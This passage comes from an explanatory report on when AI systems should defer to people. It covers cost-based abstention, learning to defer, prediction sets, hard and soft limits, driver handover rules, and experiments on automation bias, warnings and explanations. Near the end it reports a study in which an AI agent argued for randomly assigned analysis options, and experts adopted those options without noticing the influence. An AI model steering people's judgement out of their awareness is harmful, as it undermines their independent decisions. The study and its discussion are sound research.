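If a radiologist's reading costs $50 and a wrong report costs $1,000 on average, the program should defer any film with more than a 5% chance of error. The cost rule for alerts is similar, but abstention removes the AI's answer from the screen instead of leaving it there as an alert does.

The rule requires knowing only which side of a threshold each case's probability falls on, not the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a yes-or-no question in which deferring carries a fifth of the penalty for an error. The AI answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, so it gives the same answer at 88% as at 96%.

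If a model is miscalibrated, the program can make the wrong choice between answering and deferring. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is wrong on about 3% of the films to which it gives a 3% chance of error. If it is wrong on 12% of them, the program answers at an expected cost of $120 a film when it could have deferred for $50. An underconfident model can make the program defer too often. If it gives an 8% chance of error to films on which it is wrong 2% of the time, the hospital pays $50 a film to avoid an expected loss of $20.

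A hospital can correct some miscalibration by testing the program on local films with known diagnoses and moving the cut-off. This works if the films the model rates as riskier really are riskier, but not for confident mistakes, because a cut-off strict enough to catch them would also defer most of the correct answers. A model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident about one group, such as patients with scarred lungs, so the hospital should check each group separately.

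### When deferral helps

Suppose an AI is 92% accurate on 1,000 films. It answers the 800 on which it is most confident and gets 97% of them right. It defers the other 200, on which it would have scored 72%. The result depends on how well people read those 200:

| | AI alone | People score 85% on deferred films | People score 65% on deferred films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 800 | 776 | 776 | 776 |
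| Correct among the 200 | 144 | 170 | 130 |
| Total accuracy | 92.0% | 94.6% | 90.6% |

In the last column, deferral leads to worse decisions than the AI would have made alone, even though the AI correctly picked out the films on which it was weakest. Deferral improves decisions only if the radiologists score above 72%, the AI's own score on the deferred films. Their average over all films is a poor guide to whether they will. Radiologists who score 90% overall could score 65% on these 200 if what makes a film hard for the AI, such as a faint shadow, also makes it hard for people.

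Reading the deferred films also takes time and money. If each film takes ten minutes, the better outcome gains 26 correct readings for about 33 hours of work. If each reading costs $50 and each error costs $1,000, the hospital would pay $10,000 to avoid $26,000 of harm.

The example assumes that people leave the other 800 answers unchanged. If they also review those answers and change 20 from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, they lose a net 15 correct readings, more than half of the gain. Abstention can also affect how people treat the remaining advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found that this effect varied with how expert people believed they were.

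### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every deferral the same penalty. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that the classical version corresponds to an expert who is always right. Learning to defer drops that assumption and estimates how well the expert would do on each case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) defines the problem as minimising the sum of the AI's penalties on the cases it answers and the expert's penalties on the cases the AI passes on. If the expert's penalty is the same on every case, the problem reduces to ordinary abstention.

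With q for the probability that the person is wrong, and a fixed price for the person's time, the AI should defer when

p − q > C(time) / C(error)

In the worse version of the example, people got 130 of the 200 deferred films right. Suppose that 100 of the films show patients who have had chest surgery and 100 show faint shadows:

| | AI correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 films after surgery | 60 | 80 |
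| 100 films with faint shadows | 84 | 50 |

If the program defers only the films after surgery, the total is 776 + 80 + 84 = 940, or 94%. This is higher than the total for either the AI alone or the rule that deferred all 200, and deferring only these films requires half as many human readings as that rule.

Some methods train the model and the deferral rule together. A hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot do this, but it can add a deferral rule later. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) presents a way to add one by learning a score from comparisons of the model and the expert. It proves that, under certain conditions, a cut-off on this score gives the same decisions as Chow's rule.

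Learning to defer has one more way to go wrong than Chow's rule, because it estimates the person's error as well as the AI's. If the program wrongly predicts that people will read faint shadows well, it will defer those films too, and accuracy falls back to 90.6%. Estimating the person's error requires records of people's unaided decisions, which many workplaces lack. The estimate may also become inaccurate when staff leave or when a radiologist is at the end of a long shift.

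### Prediction sets and unfamiliar cases

A prediction set is a list of the answers the AI cannot rule out. In the common method, called conformal prediction, developers take X-rays with known diagnoses and record the probability the model gave to each correct diagnosis. They then choose a cut-off low enough that about 95% of those probabilities lie above it. For each new X-ray, the program lists every diagnosis whose probability is above the cut-off. If the list contains only pneumonia, the program gives that as its advice, but if it also contains tumour, the program can pass the X-ray and the list to a radiologist.

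Poor calibration alone does not invalidate the 95% figure, because the developers set the cut-off from actual results. But if the model often gives the correct diagnosis a low probability, the cut-off has to be low, and the lists may become too long to be useful.

The 95% is also an average. A program could list the correct diagnosis for 97% of 900 ordinary films and 77% of 100 difficult ones, which is still 950 out of 1,000. A list with one diagnosis may therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time. The 95% figure also depends on new films resembling the ones used to set the cut-off, so it may no longer hold after the hospital replaces its X-ray machines.

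Out-of-distribution detection looks for that change. The software compares a new film with the training data, for example by measuring how far its features lie from those of the nearest training films, and withholds advice if the distance is too great. This can catch a film on which the model would be confidently wrong, such as an X-ray of a knee filed under "chest". Some detectors instead use the model's own confidence to judge whether a film is familiar, so they can accept the knee X-ray if the model is overconfident. Distance-based detectors avoid that problem, but their cut-off can still cause false alarms, when an unusual film is easy to read, and misses, when a familiar-looking film shows a disease that was absent from the training data.

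### Hard limits and soft limits

For each limit, designers must decide whether the user may override it. A hard limit, which the user cannot override, is most justified when the user is likely to be inattentive, hurried or too trusting, because people ignore warnings in those conditions. It also protects staff from pressure, so a radiographer cannot give in to a manager who wants the blurred film processed anyway. Engineers can test a hard limit before release because its effect does not depend on what users choose to do.

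The case for a soft limit is that designers cannot foresee every situation. A hard limit that relies on a faulty sensor can block the one action that would avoid an accident. People also work around limits that seem senseless to them. If a system won't give a reading for a 17-year-old patient, a clerk may enter a false date of birth, which bypasses the limit and corrupts the record.

A soft limit, which users can override, is better than a hard one only if users can tell justified actions from harmful ones, and designers should measure whether they can before relying on their judgement. Suppose a limit blocks 100 actions, of which 90 would have been harmful and 10 were justified, and that blocking a justified action is as bad as allowing a harmful one. A hard limit produces 10 bad outcomes. If users override a soft limit for 9 of the justified actions and 18 of the harmful ones, it produces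 19. If they override it for the same 9 justified actions but only 5 harmful ones, it produces 6.

Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether limits on what pilots can make an aircraft do should be hard or soft. Airbus generally prefers hard limits, and Boeing soft ones. Kahn and colleagues conclude from accidents involving both that each approach has its own risks.

Many systems mix the two. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver can override the system at any time but cannot always switch it on. It activates only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. If it has had to stop the car because the driver did not respond, it stays off until the next engine start.

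Some limits fall between hard and soft, allowing an override but making it harder. The software can prompt for a written reason, impose a short delay or require a colleague's approval. The hospital can then review the overrides each month. If radiologists override the age limit 40 times and the readings turn out to be sound, the limit is probably too strict.

### Limits on people

An envelope can also restrict who uses the AI and how, most familiarly by requiring qualifications. Under the European aviation guidance that Werner and colleagues apply, developers identify each group of users and their responsibilities and expected expertise. Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for what users must understand about a system. They observe that drivers often receive new automated features through a software update with written notes and no test. A certificate shows that a user once understood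 the system, but the system may have changed since.

Staff time limits how many films the AI can defer, which is easy to overlook. In the deferral example, people need 33 hours to read 200 films, so a department with only 25 hours can read 150. The hospital can raise the cut-off so that the AI answers 50 more of the difficult films, or it can let those films wait. If it does neither, radiologists will probably hurry, and their accuracy may fall below the 72% at which deferral stops helping. It is better to choose in advance which films the AI will answer when staff are short.

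For the most serious decisions, an organisation may require a second person. A bank, for example, might want two officers to approve any loan above $500,000. If two people read the same medical scans, each misses 10% of tumours and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. But errors are seldom independent. If all the misses come from the hardest fifth of the scans, where each reader misses half the tumours, both will miss 5%. The second person adds still less if they see the first person's answer, or if both have seen the same AI advice. A useful rule therefore requires each person to make a judgement before seeing the other's.

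### The handover problem

When an AI passes cases beyond its limit to a person, that person tends to get the hardest ones, with little warning and too little recent practice. The ISO/SAE standard defines a driver's role by how the system is designed, so someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. This definition may settle who was responsible for driving, but it doesn't ensure that the person is ready to do it.

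UN Regulation No. 157 is one attempt to deal with the lack of warning. If the car detects an unexpected problem, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, it must immediately ask the driver to take over, and make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h it covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. The car must also turn off entertainment on its own screens when it makes the request, because the driver may have been watching a film.

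When the car can predict an event, such as a motorway exit, it must request the handover early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, it must make the request more than 500 metres before the exit to allow for 10 seconds of waiting and then braking at the regulation's normal maximum of 4 metres per second squared. Designers can therefore ease the handover by turning unexpected events into planned ones, for instance by using a weather forecast to end automated driving before the car reaches fog.

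The car also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It must warn the driver if it has not detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or a head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If the warning has no effect for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over. Counting the 10 seconds after that request, a driver who falls asleep could be unavailable for 55 seconds or more before the car begins to stop. This is tolerable only if the car can drive safely for that long without help, which is doubtful if a failing sensor caused the handover.

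The 2026 UN rules separate features that need a person to take over from those that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a feature that needs a person must confirm that they are ready before transferring control, and if nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. A vehicle that can always do this is less exposed to the handover problem, because its safety does not depend on a person responding in time.

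A radiologist with a deferred film has minutes, so time is less of a problem, but difficulty and lack of practice remain. Before the hospital bought the program, its radiologists read all 1,000 films, and the 800 easier ones kept them familiar with what normal lungs look like. Now they decide only the 200 hardest. The 85% in the deferral example may have been measured before the program arrived. If that figure falls by more than 13 percentage points as their skill declines, deferral will do more harm than good, even if the AI hasn't changed.

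The hospital could send radiologists a random 5% of the films the AI would have answered, without the AI's reading. Reading those 40 films would take less than seven hours. The radiologists would get practice on ordinary cases, and the hospital could use the results to check whether the AI is still right on 97% of the films it answers. The hospital would learn little about how well people read the deferred films, so it would also need a second radiologist to reread some of those. Drivers have no equivalent unless they switch the system off, preferably in conditions as difficult as those in which the car would hand over control.

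## Experiments on warning people that the AI may be wrong

An AI's advice usually looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A warning leaves the advice on the screen but gives the person a reason to doubt it, either in general or in that particular case. In most experiments on these warnings, researchers plant errors in the advice and count how many of the errors people accept.

### How much harm wrong advice does

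AI mistakes can mislead even doctors who have been trained in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT, and half could consult advice with planted errors in three of the six cases. Assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the other group averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

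Those averages understate the effect because they include the other three vignettes, where neither group's advice contained planted errors. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the vignettes that contained them. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI access, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

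Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect in an earlier experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

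The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 7% of AI-assisted estimates, used a working AI that made its own errors. The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But when experts followed its advice across the 25% threshold that determines whether a DNA test is reliable, they moved from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. An AI can therefore make people more accurate on average and still cause slightly more errors than it corrects at the threshold used to make a decision.

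Lay people seem to be worse than experts at telling good AI advice from bad. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports puzzle experiments in which people who opened a chatbot followed its correct answers more than 90% of the time and its incorrect ones about 80% of the time. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which non-experts tended to trust wrong diagnostic advice, while clinicians were more likely to recognise the mistakes. A warning can do more to help people who cannot find the mistake themselves, but they may also be less able to tell whether the warning is justified.

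### A benchmark score and a traffic light

The group that ran the 2025 trial has since tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two AI-trained physicians evaluated six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the vignettes, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice. The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

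The traffic light's color depended on three language models' ratings of the advice. Under the plan in the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, each model would rate its confidence that the recommendation was right, and the software would average the three ratings. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was between that and 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%. A standard safety warning would stay on the screen even when the light was green.

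Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), a result compatible with either a trivial benefit or a large one. The score combined several parts of diagnostic reasoning, including evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps, so the difference does not mean 7.6 more correct diagnoses in every hundred.

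The experiment cannot show which part of the warning worked, because every physician in the treatment group saw both parts. Separating their effects would have required four groups: no warning, the benchmark score only, the traffic light only, and both. The benchmark score costs almost nothing to display, but it is the same for every case, so it can only raise or lower people's trust overall. The traffic light can direct their attention to particular cases, but it requires three models to rate every recommendation. If the benchmark score produced the whole gain, a hospital would have no reason to pay for the traffic light.

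The 7.6 points are also an average over vignettes with flawed and sound advice. They could reflect a gain of about 15 points on the three vignettes with flawed advice and no change on the others. They could also reflect a gain of 20 points with flawed advice and a loss of about 5 with sound advice, if the warning made physicians doubt good advice. The second possibility would be much less desirable in a clinic, where most of the advice is presumably right.

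Errors were probably easier for the traffic light to detect in the trial than they would be in practice, because researchers had planted them and another model with the relevant medical knowledge could recognise them. A mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself may come from a gap in its training data that the other models share, so a fairer test would use natural mistakes. The registered plan also named GPT-5.1 as one of the three raters, so the advising model would in effect be rating its own advice.

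The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians, and neither had both a group with error-free advice and a group with a warning. Comparing them therefore gives only an unreliable estimate that the warning recovers about half of the 14 points lost to bad advice. A single experiment with both groups could measure how much of the loss a warning recovers.

### A failing AI that few people noticed

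Telling people how accurate an AI is can also reassure them when it should not. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) told 48 participants that an AI for classifying heart sounds had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers then made the AI fail in stages. They call the participants physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students and about 40% were residents still working under supervision.

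Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 90% of recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to record their own answer first, a form of cognitive forcing, and could then revise it.

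In the first block, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly, fewer than the AI alone would have. By the last block, this had fallen to 58%. The AI was always wrong in that block and each question had only two possible answers, so the other 42% of participants' final answers matched the AI's wrong answer. Anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer.

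Few participants realised that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked them afterwards about the experiment, 12.5% mentioned it, and 37.5% reported noticing it when asked specifically about changes in the system. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. A person with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person would do alone. Participants did not meet the first standard when the AI was good. They did not meet the second in the other three blocks, where they beat the AI but did worse than people had done before seeing its advice.

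An older meta-analysis of 106 experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better one when that was the AI, and to do better when that was the person. The first block of the heart-sounds trial fits this pattern. The later blocks do not, because people were then better than the AI and its advice still made them do worse. One likely reason is that they did not know they were better. They had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, and nobody corrected that figure when it stopped being true.

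This also helps reconcile the heart-sounds trial with the traffic-light trial. Participants in both learned the AI's overall accuracy. The figure works as a warning only if it is lower than people would have assumed, and only while it remains accurate. If an AI scored 96% in validation but 60% on a hospital's new equipment, giving users the 96% figure would make its errors more persuasive.

### Why thinking first did not help

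In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that cognitive forcing, such as having people answer before they see the AI's advice, could reduce over-reliance on AI. Schlicker and colleagues expected participants who answered first to catch more of the AI's errors, but overall these participants did no better than those who saw the advice straight away. In the last block they did worse, with 52% correct against 65%. Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the standard error of that difference is about 7 points. The result therefore gives little reason to think that answering first does harm, but it does give reason to doubt that answering first is enough to help people catch the AI's errors.

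The method failed because participants lost confidence in the answers they recorded before seeing the advice. Those answers did not become less accurate over the four blocks, so participants could still hear the heart murmurs, but their confidence in them fell sooner than their trust in the AI. As the AI disagreed with them more often, many apparently concluded that they were the ones making mistakes. In the strong form of automation bias, people have seen the contrary evidence and defer anyway. This experiment is better evidence of that than the pathology experiment, because participants made their own judgement only moments before seeing the AI's, whereas the pathologists had a two-week break in between.

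Cognitive forcing makes people form their own opinion but gives them no reason to prefer it to the AI's. A warning about the particular case might give them one, but the heart-sounds trial didn't test the two together. Schlicker and colleagues also point out that requiring an independent answer takes extra time but may preserve diagnostic skill, a benefit that a 40-recording experiment could not detect.

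Participants also had little evidence of how accurate the AI was. The procedure did not include giving them the right answer after each recording, so their main clue was how often the AI disagreed with them. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI. In ten recordings, the doctor should expect about 2.6 disagreements when the AI is 90% accurate, 4.4 when it is 60% accurate and 5 when it is 50% accurate. A rise from three disagreements to four or five could easily be chance. In the last block the expected number rises to 8, which is much harder to attribute to chance, but by then the doctor may have lost confidence.

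The decline would have been obvious to anyone who could see all the answers. The 24 participants who answered first made 240 classifications in each block, and on the same assumptions, their disagreements with the AI would have risen from about 62 in the first block to 106 in the second. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. Recording doctors' first answers may therefore be more useful for alerting the hospital than for making individual doctors more careful.

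### Explanations that persuade

Another way to help people judge advice is to show them the reasons for it. In principle, a doctor who reads a bad argument will reject its conclusion. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and a short description, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, with the model's errors left uncorrected.

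| Format of the advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |

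The ranges show how the figures varied with whether the explanation itself was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. When a wrong diagnosis came with a wrong explanation, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if they saw detailed reasoning and 30.6% of the time if they saw almost none. The advantage over the bare diagnosis seems to have come mostly from radiologists accepting more of the right advice and from the model giving more of it, because the model was more accurate when it reasoned step by step.

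The researchers checked whether the model's accuracy explained the result. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether each answer was correct. But when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit. The comparison of wrong diagnoses also rests on few cases. With about 25 radiologists in a group and four wrong diagnoses out of 20, the 30.4% comes from roughly 100 answers.

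Radiologists accepted wrong advice far more often when it came as a ranked list. This is the most surprising result, because doctors learn to write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon, and a designer could easily expect the alternatives to work as a mild warning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth. Some of the difference could also be due to the particular cases the model got wrong in each format.

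The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. The radiologists would have done better on average by accepting all of its output, so a warning that made them more suspicious without helping them find the errors would have lowered their scores.

### Evidence and stated confidence

An explanation is the AI's own account of why it is right. Evidence, such as the document or test result behind the advice, lets people check that account. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied the two together by asking 208 crowd workers to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. The screen showed the verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage and two source documents that people could click to open. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and some saw an explanation of why the AI was or was not certain. Participants then chose whether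 to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

Participants most often named the evidence as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was correct or certain. They used it less when they had an explanation, but went back to it if the explanation seemed inadequate. The more people trusted the AI, the more they tended to rely on its explanations rather than the evidence. A fluent explanation may therefore draw attention away from the evidence, particularly among people who trust the AI more and most need to check it.

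The layout probably encouraged people to read the documents. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants clicked source links only 22–28% of the time. In their own pilot sessions, people given unlimited time read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI, so the researchers set a limit of five minutes per claim. Evidence on the same screen takes little effort to check, and the alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people check much more when checking is easy. Participants' reports of what was useful are weaker evidence than measured improvements in their decisions, because people do not always know what influenced them.

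A confidence display is easier to read than a document, but its usefulness depends on the accuracy of the underlying estimate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that displays of certainty affect how much people over-rely on AI, and that language models still cannot reliably estimate their own uncertainty. Warren and colleagues cite research in which a verbal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance. If a model hedges at random, though, the phrase will reduce trust in correct answers as well as wrong ones.

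The traffic light in the 2026 trial showed confidence based on the three models' ratings. Under the registered rule, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% would produce an orange light, and ratings of 95%, 90% and 82% would produce a red one, although their average is 89%. Unless the models often give ratings of 100%, green would be rare and red would cover everything from slight doubt to near-certain error, so a physician might learn more from the number than from the colour.

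Good confidence displays would be most valuable on difficult cases. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), an experiment with an automated adviser on avoiding collisions, predicted from earlier research that people would depend on the adviser more for harder problems, even though it performed worse on them. People have good reason to want help with a problem they find difficult, and a low confidence figure would let them see that the machine is also more likely to get it wrong.

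### General disclaimers

The most common warning is probably the disclaimer at the bottom of a chatbot's window that AI can make mistakes. The evidence on such disclaimers is mostly indirect and not encouraging. The physicians in the 2025 trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, which is a far stronger general warning than one line of text. They still did much worse when the advice contained errors.

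Telling people that a judgement came from an AI may reduce their scrutiny of it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers could correct an unfairly harsh grade. They were significantly less likely to do so if they believed that an AI, rather than another person, had made the error. The teachers may have taken the label "graded by AI" as a sign that the grade was objective, although such a label is meant to prompt a check.

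A disclaimer also has the same wording in every case. People can respond by checking everything, which removes much of the benefit of using an AI, or by checking nothing. A warning about a particular case can at least help them choose what to check.

### Advice that is neither right nor wrong

The experiments described so far all had correct answers. Professionals also make choices on which experts could reasonably disagree, where an alert has no error to detect. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) studied such choices in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study for the AI company Anthropic. Fifty specialists in causal analysis worked on a dataset with an AI agent and then recommended a policy. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the study, the task took about an hour and was about whether a fictional farming cooperative should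 expand or end an advisory programme.

The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each, such as which statistical method to use. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because the coin would have matched their own preference half the time. The share who chose a given option was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, which suggests that the coin flip determined roughly seven in ten decisions.

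Already having an opinion gave participants limited protection. Among those who had taken a side, the agent's opposition raised the rate of switching by 53 percentage points. This is consistent with the failure of cognitive forcing in the heart-sounds trial, although participants here may have switched because the agent gave them a good argument.

Most participants did not describe the agent as an influence. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. These results are a reason for caution about experiments that ask people what they relied on. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) points out that people usually assume the expert still makes the important decisions when an agent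 does the work.

None of this was over-reliance as the field normally defines it, because the advice was not wrong. The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect of 17 percentage points. As KIberblick notes, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which gives somewhat less protection against adjusting the plan to the data, but an effect as large as 72 points is unlikely to be an artefact of that. Warning these specialists that the AI may be mistaken would not have helped, because it was not mistaken. It would have been more useful to tell them that another option was equally defensible and give the case for it.

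### Errors are rarer outside the laboratory

Planting errors lets researchers study how people respond to them with fewer cases. If an AI is wrong once in a hundred cases, a physician who diagnoses six vignettes will probably see no errors. Qazi and colleagues therefore made half of the advice wrong wherever they planted errors in their two trials, and the heart-sounds AI was wrong on 20 of its 40 recordings. An AI that is wrong half the time would rarely be used in a clinic, so researchers have to ask how the results would change if errors were less common.

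Warnings would be less believable if the AI were wrong less often, because a larger share of them would be false alarms. In the insurance example, where 5% of the answers were wrong, 30% of the detector's alerts were right. With the same detector, that share would be 89% in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision warning that was prone either to false alarms or to misses. People complied less with the warning that gave false alarms, and they relied less on the silence of the warning that missed collisions. In the earlier experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, possibly because people notice a false alarm more easily than a miss. When Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error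 equally noticeable, trust fell by similar amounts for both. If a warning about AI advice moves from the laboratory to a workplace where the AI makes few errors, the warning becomes more prone to false alarms, so people will probably comply with it less.

Rarer errors also change the balance between the good and the harm that a warning does. Suppose a warning leads people to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong recommendations, but also 5 more of every 100 right ones. To keep the example simple, suppose that rejecting wrong advice always leads to a right decision and rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one. Over 1,000 recommendations the results would be:

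| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors prevented | Errors caused | Net change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 25 | 75 more |
| 20% | 40 | 40 | none |
| 5% | 10 | about 48 | about 38 fewer |

The first row is a gain of 7.5 percentage points, close to the 7.6 that Qazi and colleagues measured. The same warning would make decisions worse in a clinic where 5% of the advice was wrong. With g for the increase in the rate at which people reject wrong advice and l for the increase in the rate at which they reject right advice, a warning raises the number of right decisions only if the share of wrong advice is greater than

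l / (g + l)

These rejection figures are invented, and the real ones could be better. Someone who rejects correct advice may still reach the right answer independently, and accepting one error may do more harm than needlessly rejecting several correct answers. A warning that appears on only a few cases will also cause fewer needless rejections than a general one. But if a trial reports only the average score at a 50% error rate, readers can't tell whether the warning would help at a realistic error rate. To show this, researchers need to report separately how often people followed correct and incorrect advice, with and without the warning.

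Frequent errors may also make people more alert. A physician who finds a serious mistake in the second vignette has more reason to be suspicious of the rest than someone who has seen 300 correct recommendations in a row. Experiments with many errors could therefore underestimate how readily people accept a rare error at work, and so how much a good warning could help. In the heart-sounds trial, however, most participants did not notice that the AI was failing even when half of its answers were wrong, which suggests that this effect has limits.

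### Stakes and time

Physicians may take less care with a vignette than they would at work, because no patient suffers if they get it wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment that varied the stakes. The researchers deliberately chose an AI that was usually wrong on their questions. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without AI, 9% with it, and 16% with both AI and a financial incentive. The incentive restored 7 of the 18 percentage points lost, which suggests that low stakes explain some, but not most, of the over-reliance seen in experiments.

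However, a small payment is a poor substitute for responsibility for a patient, and greater responsibility does not necessarily make people less reliant on a tool. Professionals may follow it because doing so protects them if something goes wrong, as the Canadian judges and lawyers showed.

People at work also face time pressure, which many experiments leave out. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a ten-second countdown on half the images. When wrong advice led pathologists to abandon a correct judgement, their new estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. If people have no time to investigate a warning, it may only make them more anxious about accepting the advice.

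The experiments are also short. A physician who sees six traffic lights in one session has no time to develop alert fatigue, and the novelty of the lights may make the physician more attentive. Trials this short can show whether people respond to a new warning, but studies in live clinics are needed to find out whether they still respond after several months.

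## Experiments on AI that withholds advice

An AI that withholds advice, unlike one that adds a warning, gives people no wrong advice to follow. Researchers have usually estimated the benefit by simulation, substituting people's unaided answers for the AI's wherever the AI would have deferred, much as in the example with 1,000 chest X-rays. This method is valid only if people decide the cases the AI passes to them as they would have without any AI, and experiments with real participants have found that they often decide them differently.

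### Telling people that the AI deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) had 198 people judge whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI had deferred all 80 photographs because it was unsure of them. Each participant saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's uncertain answer and 20 with both. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the note alone. The researchers suggest that people took the note as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but the study did not measure effort.

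Showing the AI's answer lowered accuracy overall. When the answer was right, showing it without the note raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and when it was wrong, showing it lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. The pictures the AI got wrong tended to be hard for people too. People were mostly guessing on these pictures, so they were easy to sway.

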